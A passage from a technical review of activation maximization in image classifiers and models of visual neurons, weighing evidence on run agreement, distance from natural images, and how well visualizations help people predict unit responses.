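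To find the rest of the ridge, Cadena and colleagues searched for several images at once. They maximized the images' activations plus λ times the smallest distance between any two images, with another term favouring natural-looking images. They measured distance between the preceding layer's responses, so shifted copies of an image count as different. Averaging the squared distances would work less well because, on a perfectly flat ridge, six images at evenly spaced phases have the same average as three at one phase and three at the opposite phase.

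For each unit, they used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its value without the distance term. Adding the term at least doubled the smallest distance for all 256 units in one early layer of VGG-19, and increased it up to a hundredfold for some. They concluded from this measurement that random starts miss much of what these units respond to.

The hundredfold increase depends on the two most similar images in each set. It therefore shows that at least two of the six original runs ended at almost the same image, but not that all six did. If a unit had five distinct maxima and every run ended at one of them, at least two of the six runs would have to end at the same one.

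The same problem affects the comparison with untrained networks. Cadena and colleagues found much smaller increases in a VGG-19 with random weights and concluded that training creates the invariance. But if the runs in the random network had already ended far apart, the distance between them could not have increased much. The distances before rescaling would show whether this was the case, and whether untrained units give less agreement between starts.

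For units that respond to a periodic texture regardless of its phase, r* would correctly treat shifted pictures as alike. Averaging two of the diverse pictures for these texture units spoiled the texture and lowered the activation. Other units respond to a shape in a fixed place, such as a circle in the lower half of the image, but tolerate changes in its size and colour. For these shape units, averaging two of the diverse pictures and rescaling the result to their length usually gave another strongly activating picture, so the pictures are probably parts of one broad region rather than separate peaks. ResNet-50 had very few texture units in its early layers, so the findings for VGG-19 do not apply to all image classifiers.

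### A hundred runs on models of visual neurons

Neuroscientists have produced some of the most careful comparisons between runs. They show photographs to an animal, record its neurons' responses and train a network to predict them. They can then maximize the predicted response by ordinary gradient ascent.

In *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019) trained a separate small network for each neuron they studied in the mouse primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. They then ran activation maximization 100 times per neuron, with penalties that kept the images smooth. They expected the runs to find different maxima and hoped to learn about the neuron from the differences.

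Every resulting image had a predicted response above 99% of the largest response recorded from that neuron. This gives a lower bound on the height each run reached but doesn't measure how much the runs differed. The networks also passed their output through a sigmoid, which shrinks differences near the top, as a classifier's probabilities do.

There is better evidence on whether different starts reach the same pattern. Ukita and colleagues counted two images as shifted copies if their correlation exceeded 0.7 at the best shift. On average, 96.5% of a neuron's image pairs met this condition, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points across neurons. For some neurons the images fell into several clusters, but these mostly contained the same bars in different positions. The result would be stronger with a baseline that paired images from different neurons, because many neurons in this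 area prefer bars, and smooth images of bars can match fairly well by chance.

Simulated cells made it possible to check the results against known answers. For simple cells, the images from different starts differed mainly by shifts along the bars, which hardly change the picture. For complex cells, they also differed by shifts across the bars, as expected.

Ukita and colleagues also simulated cells that respond to a bar pattern at any of 36 orientations, 5 degrees apart, and ran 1,000 searches for each cell. Searches from different starts reached about the same height, with every predicted response above 99% of the largest response in the simulated data, but they ended at many different orientations.

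Such a cell takes the largest of 36 filter responses, so each filter is a local maximum on the sphere of permitted images. The valleys between these maxima can be very shallow. If neighbouring filters have a correlation of 0.95, the activation halfway between them is still 98.7% of the peak, so there is little practical difference between 36 maxima and one ridge.

Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, introduced a way to test such predictions by showing the synthesized images to the same animal. They sought one most exciting image per neuron. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, extended the method to 20 images per neuron. They started from the most exciting image and made the 20 images as different from one another as possible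 while keeping each predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum.

When Ding and colleagues showed these sets to eight mice, the 500 neurons tested responded on average at 75% of their response to the best image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. The variety therefore exists in real neurons as well as in the model, although the test used neurons chosen for high predicted diversity. Across a larger sample of 10,228 neurons, diversity varied continuously, from neurons with nearly identical images to neurons that resembled complex cells. Many neurons combined the two types, so one part of the image had to contain a fixed pattern while the other could contain any portion of a certain texture.

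A control experiment showed that the strong images lie in particular directions from the best one. When Ding and colleagues moved the same distance from the best image in random directions, the neurons responded much more weakly. This fits a ridge better than a broad dome, where the response would be about the same in every direction.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, examined the shape of peaks more directly, in the series of monkey visual areas that leads to object recognition. They searched a generator's space for strongly activating images, then recorded neurons' responses to images around each peak. The responses fell off in smooth bell-shaped curves over a very wide range of image changes. Peaks in higher areas appeared to depend on more image features than peaks in primary visual cortex.

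Wide, smooth peaks help explain why a search can succeed from a distant start, but they do not show that each neuron has only one peak. Moving away from the best image a search has found will usually lower the response, whether or not a second peak exists elsewhere.

### Several facets of one unit

Shifts and small deformations account for much of the variety among the patterns that activate a unit in early layers or in models of primary visual cortex. A unit near the output of a classifier, however, can respond to pictures with almost nothing in common. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, produced these different kinds of picture by starting from blurred photographs instead of random images.

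For a class output of CaffeNet, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" (Nguyen et al., 2016) grouped about 1,300 training photographs of the class into ten clusters according to the network's responses. It averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and started one run from each average. Runs for the "grocery store" unit produced rows of fruit from some starts and a shopfront from another. Runs for the "bell pepper" unit produced red, yellow and green peppers, singly or in groups.

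Such pictures might retain the colours and layout of their starts only because the ascent ended too soon. Nguyen and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they mixed two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started the ascent from each mixture. The resulting image usually showed one facet or the other, not a blend. In one series, the images switched between ostrich heads against a blue sky and whole ostriches on a grassy plain.

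If the two facets lay on one flat ridge, gradually changing the start should gradually change the result, as it does for the phase of a complex cell. A sudden switch suggests two separate basins. However, the search included smoothing and random shifts, so these are basins of the search with those changes, not necessarily of the unit's activation.

Some basins also appear to be much larger than others. Runs that started from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers ended at whole peppers. For some hidden units, even very different starts converged. For example, runs from pictures of a white photocopier and a truck both ended at something like a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that common facets may have larger basins, but also that the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. A dominant basin could keep random starts from reaching the other facets.

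*Feature Visualization* also pushes several images apart during the search, as Cadena and colleagues do, but compares the images by their Gram matrices. The matrix entry for channels i and j of a layer is the product of their responses, summed over all positions. Shifting an image sideways shifts all the responses together, so the sum hardly changes. Shifted copies therefore count as the same, and the search has to find a different texture or object.

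For example, ordinary ascent on one GoogLeNet channel produced an image of the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur. Photographs broadly supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. A later channel responded to several kinds of ball.

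A diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to the images. It can also hold images below a peak, so they need not be local maxima of the unit's activation. Such images show that a unit responds strongly to different pictures, but not that ascent on the unit alone would stop at those pictures from different starts. To test this, one could remove the term and continue the ascent. The images would move back together if they were on the same peak and stay apart if they were on different ones.

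### The effect of showing the best run

Publishing only the best of several runs can make agreement between runs look much better than it is. Suppose each run reaches a unit's highest peak with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends somewhere different every time. Two single runs agree only 4% of the time. But the best of nine runs comes from the highest peak 87% of the time, so two experimenters who each show their best of nine would agree on about 75% of units. Selection also raises the reported height. If activations vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of ten runs is on average about 15% above the mean.

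Selection affects most of this evidence. Xiao and Kreiman report the best of the last 20 images in each search. Nguyen and colleagues say they picked their examples of hidden units by hand to show variety, which exaggerates disagreement instead. Ukita and colleagues kept only the 1,160 of 2,465 neurons whose responses the network predicted well, so the agreement they found applies to the roughly half that were easier to model.

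In the table rows marked "by design", the experimenters chose the minimum activation or forced the images apart, so those entries are not independent findings about random starts.

| Study | Network | Starts per unit | Agreement in height | Agreement in pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Small networks for digits and photographic patches | 9 random | Quite close, no figures | Mostly the same, by eye |
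| Xiao and Kreiman | CaffeNet, through a generator | 10 random | Standard deviation under 10% | Pixels differ, colours and shapes alike |
| Cadena and colleagues | Simulated complex cell | 6 random | At least 80% of the maximum at every phase | 4 of 6 at the same image |
| Cadena and colleagues | VGG-19, early layers | Several random, pushed apart | Average above 90%, by design | Far more varied than without the push |
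| Ukita and colleagues | Models of mouse neurons | 100 | All above 99% of the largest recorded response | 96.5% of pairs are shifted copies |
| Ukita and colleagues | Models of simulated rotation-invariant cells | 1,000 | All above 99% of the largest simulated response | Different orientations |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CaffeNet, class outputs | 10 averaged photographs | Not measured | Several facets, sometimes one |
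| *Feature Visualization* | GoogLeNet | Several, pushed apart | Not measured | Several facets, by design |
| Ding and colleagues | Models of mouse neurons | 20 images from one peak | At least 85% predicted, by design | From nearly identical to very different |

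## Evidence on how far the ascent stays from natural images

A random start does not look like a photograph, and nothing in plain gradient ascent pushes the image towards photographs. Training adjusts a network's weights according to its errors on the training images and does not directly limit a unit's response to other images. So if the search runs mostly through images unlike those in the training set, a unit's behaviour on the training images cannot by itself explain why the search succeeds. For example, the simple-data explanation attributes the agreement found in 2009 to training images that form one clump for each unit. But to guide a search that starts from noise, the activation must also slope up towards that clump from far outside it, and the training images do not guarantee this.

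### Images and activations outside the natural range

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the images that activation maximization produces. They applied the method from *Feature Visualization* to the class outputs of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and took 15 images from each of 35,000 runs, spread from early to late in the search. On images held back from training, the classifier recognised 99.3% of the synthetic images and 99.7% of the photographs. Even if all its mistakes on synthetic images had fallen on the last image of a run, it would still have recognised about 90% of them. The runs therefore rarely end at an image that could pass for a photograph. However, a classifier can succeed by detecting faint texture alone, so this result does not measure how far the images are from photographs.

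Geirhos and colleagues also report that visualizations usually activate units far above the level that natural images reach, although they give no figures for the gap. The maximum of such a unit, or at least its highest known activation, is in a region with no training examples. In a network trained to resist adversarial changes, visualizations and natural images produced closer activations, and some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to their visualization.

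Görgün and colleagues found the opposite for 90 inner units of an ordinary ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 50 photographs that excited it most. A Fourier visualization excited the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only about 31% of the time, and a MACO visualization about 26% of the time. Whether the ascent exceeds the natural range may depend on the search settings. Görgün and colleagues applied MACO's random crops and added noise to both methods, which lowers the final activation, while Geirhos and colleagues used milder shifts, rotations and size changes.

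### The route through the layers

A visualization could look strange and still excite the same units as a photograph on its way through the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations in each layer of Inception-V1 for three kinds of image pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane
- a photograph of a class and a visualization of that class's output unit

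They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each image and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same for both images and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If s_same, s_diff and s_vis are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair, the normalized score of the visualizations is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

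A visualization scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the visualization and photographs of its class, the score is 0.1.

The experiment used ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualizations of each, and covered 138 layers and sub-layers. The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were as similar to photographs of pizza as to visualizations of "cat". The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same overall result.

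Part of the late rise is unavoidable, because a class output is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. An image can raise that output only by increasing activations with positive weights or decreasing those with negative weights, and photographs of the class tend to do the same. Activations in earlier layers are less constrained, because many different patterns there can produce the same result in later layers.

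A score near 0 is weaker evidence of strangeness than it may seem. It means that the visualization is about as similar to photographs of its class as photographs of other classes are, and those are still natural images. In early layers, photographs of the same class may be hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, and the score then divides by this small difference. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01. The measure also compares activations position by position, so a visualization that repeats a cat's eye all over the image could score badly even if it activates the right channels. Summing each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much this matters.

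The visualizations might also score badly just because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two photographic baselines with NINCO, a set of photographs that contains none of the classes Inception-V1 learned. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph of its class. This shows that the network processes unfamiliar objects consistently. But the test compared NINCO photographs only with each other, and two of the same class could be alike even if both differ from everything in the training set.

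Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that ascent can raise a class output without reproducing the responses in early and middle layers that photographs of the class share. So, at least for networks like this one, explaining why ascent works requires explaining how the network responds to patterns outside the training data. Nobody has run the same comparison on the small networks of 2009.

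### What the maximum can reveal about other images

The same gap between data and visualizations limits what a user can learn about a unit from a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a prediction problem. They assume that the search has worked perfectly, so the user knows the images with the highest and lowest activation and both activation values. The visualization is reliable if the user can then predict the unit's activation for any other image. The paper considers three standards for this prediction: the exact activation, the activation within a given error, and only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

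A user can always guess the midpoint between the two extremes, which is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of prediction guarantees anything better. The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes but very different values in between. With a single input x between 0 and 1 and r for the ReLU, they can be

f₁(x) = r(2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − r(1 − 2x).

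Both f₁ and f₂ are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. f₁ stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs, while f₂ climbs first and stays at 1 from halfway on. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The flat parts create ties for the highest or lowest value, but a slight tilt removes the ties and changes little else. Both functions are small ReLU networks, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network does not help.

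Stronger assumptions about the function help little. The proof also covers functions that only rise or only fall, since f₁ and f₂ never decrease. Knowing that the function is convex can reduce the guaranteed error, but never below a quarter of the range. A known limit on the function's slope helps only if the limit is low; with one input, it must be less than twice the average slope between the two extremes. Exact prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable.

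When each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the images that minimize and maximize a function, together with their activations, may not identify it, even if it is a linear function of two pixels. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity comes from limiting the pixels separately. If the search instead fixes the length of the image at ρ, as in 2009, the image that maximizes a linear unit points along the unit's weights w. The difference between the highest and lowest activations is 2ρ‖w‖, and their average is the bias, so the images and their activations determine the unit completely.

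These worst-case results show that a misleading unit can exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces one. They did show that someone can alter the visualizations of real networks while keeping behaviour on natural images essentially the same. A network's behaviour on natural images therefore does not determine where the ascent ends.

### How well people predict a unit's response

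In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether visualizations help people predict how ordinary units respond to photographs. Participants saw reference images that strongly excited a channel of Inception-V1 and others that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic visualizations as references, 92% with photographs as references, and close to the 50% expected by chance without references.

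So the images that ascent finds share something with the photographs that excite the same unit, even if the two kinds of image excite different units in earlier layers. The task was easy, though, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses. The search also used the image priors of *Feature Visualization*, so the result does not show that people could learn as much from plain ascent.

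Some of the correct answers may have come from elimination, with participants ruling out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of task for two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These carry almost no information about what excites the unit, yet people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Borowski and colleagues avoided this problem in one condition of a second experiment, where participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph, so the synthetic image was still informative, but much less so than one would infer from the 82%.

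Colin and colleagues also introduced a test in which people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond, so they cannot answer by ruling out a second photograph. Median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. Participants saw one MACO image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded in those photographs, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the synthetic image.

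The shape of the ascent may be related to how well people understand a unit. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. People in an earlier study had tended to predict a unit's responses better if its gradients turned less at the beginning of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36. This fits the idea that nearly linear units are easier to describe by one image. But the correlation weakened when the angles were measured over the whole run, and there was no correlation with a second measure, how far the run strayed from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

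### Separating causes from what accompanies them

Distance from natural images can also be an advantage. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to the bird in a photograph but not to the branch it sits on, the input gradient won't add a branch. Ascent can separate the two only by making images that the dataset lacks. A strong image prior makes the results more realistic, but it can also add the branch, even though the unit doesn't respond to it.

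Geirhos and colleagues also still call visualizations a useful tool. They recommend using them alongside photographs and other methods to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more stringently in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. If visualizations isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should help more in this task than photographs do.

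The study found no significant difference between synthetic references and photographs among ordinary participants. Their accuracy was 67% with either kind of reference and 60% with none, with 50 participants in each group. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered gave 63%. The two lead authors also took the test and scored 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as further evidence that photographs are more informative.

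This is strong evidence against the practical advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence about the images themselves, because a visualization may contain the cause in a form people cannot read. The squares were also 90 pixels wide, too large to separate an eye from the face around it in many photographs.

Görgün and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 42 people and nine inner units of ResNet-50. Accuracy was 87.3% with Fourier visualizations, 88.9% with MACO and 95.2% with their own method, which matches the activations of real images. If each person saw one method per unit, each percentage is based on 126 answers, and Fourier and MACO differ by only two. The scores are much higher than in 2021, but the units and photographs were different. Görgün and colleagues report no group without references, so the scores could be higher because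 their questions were easier.
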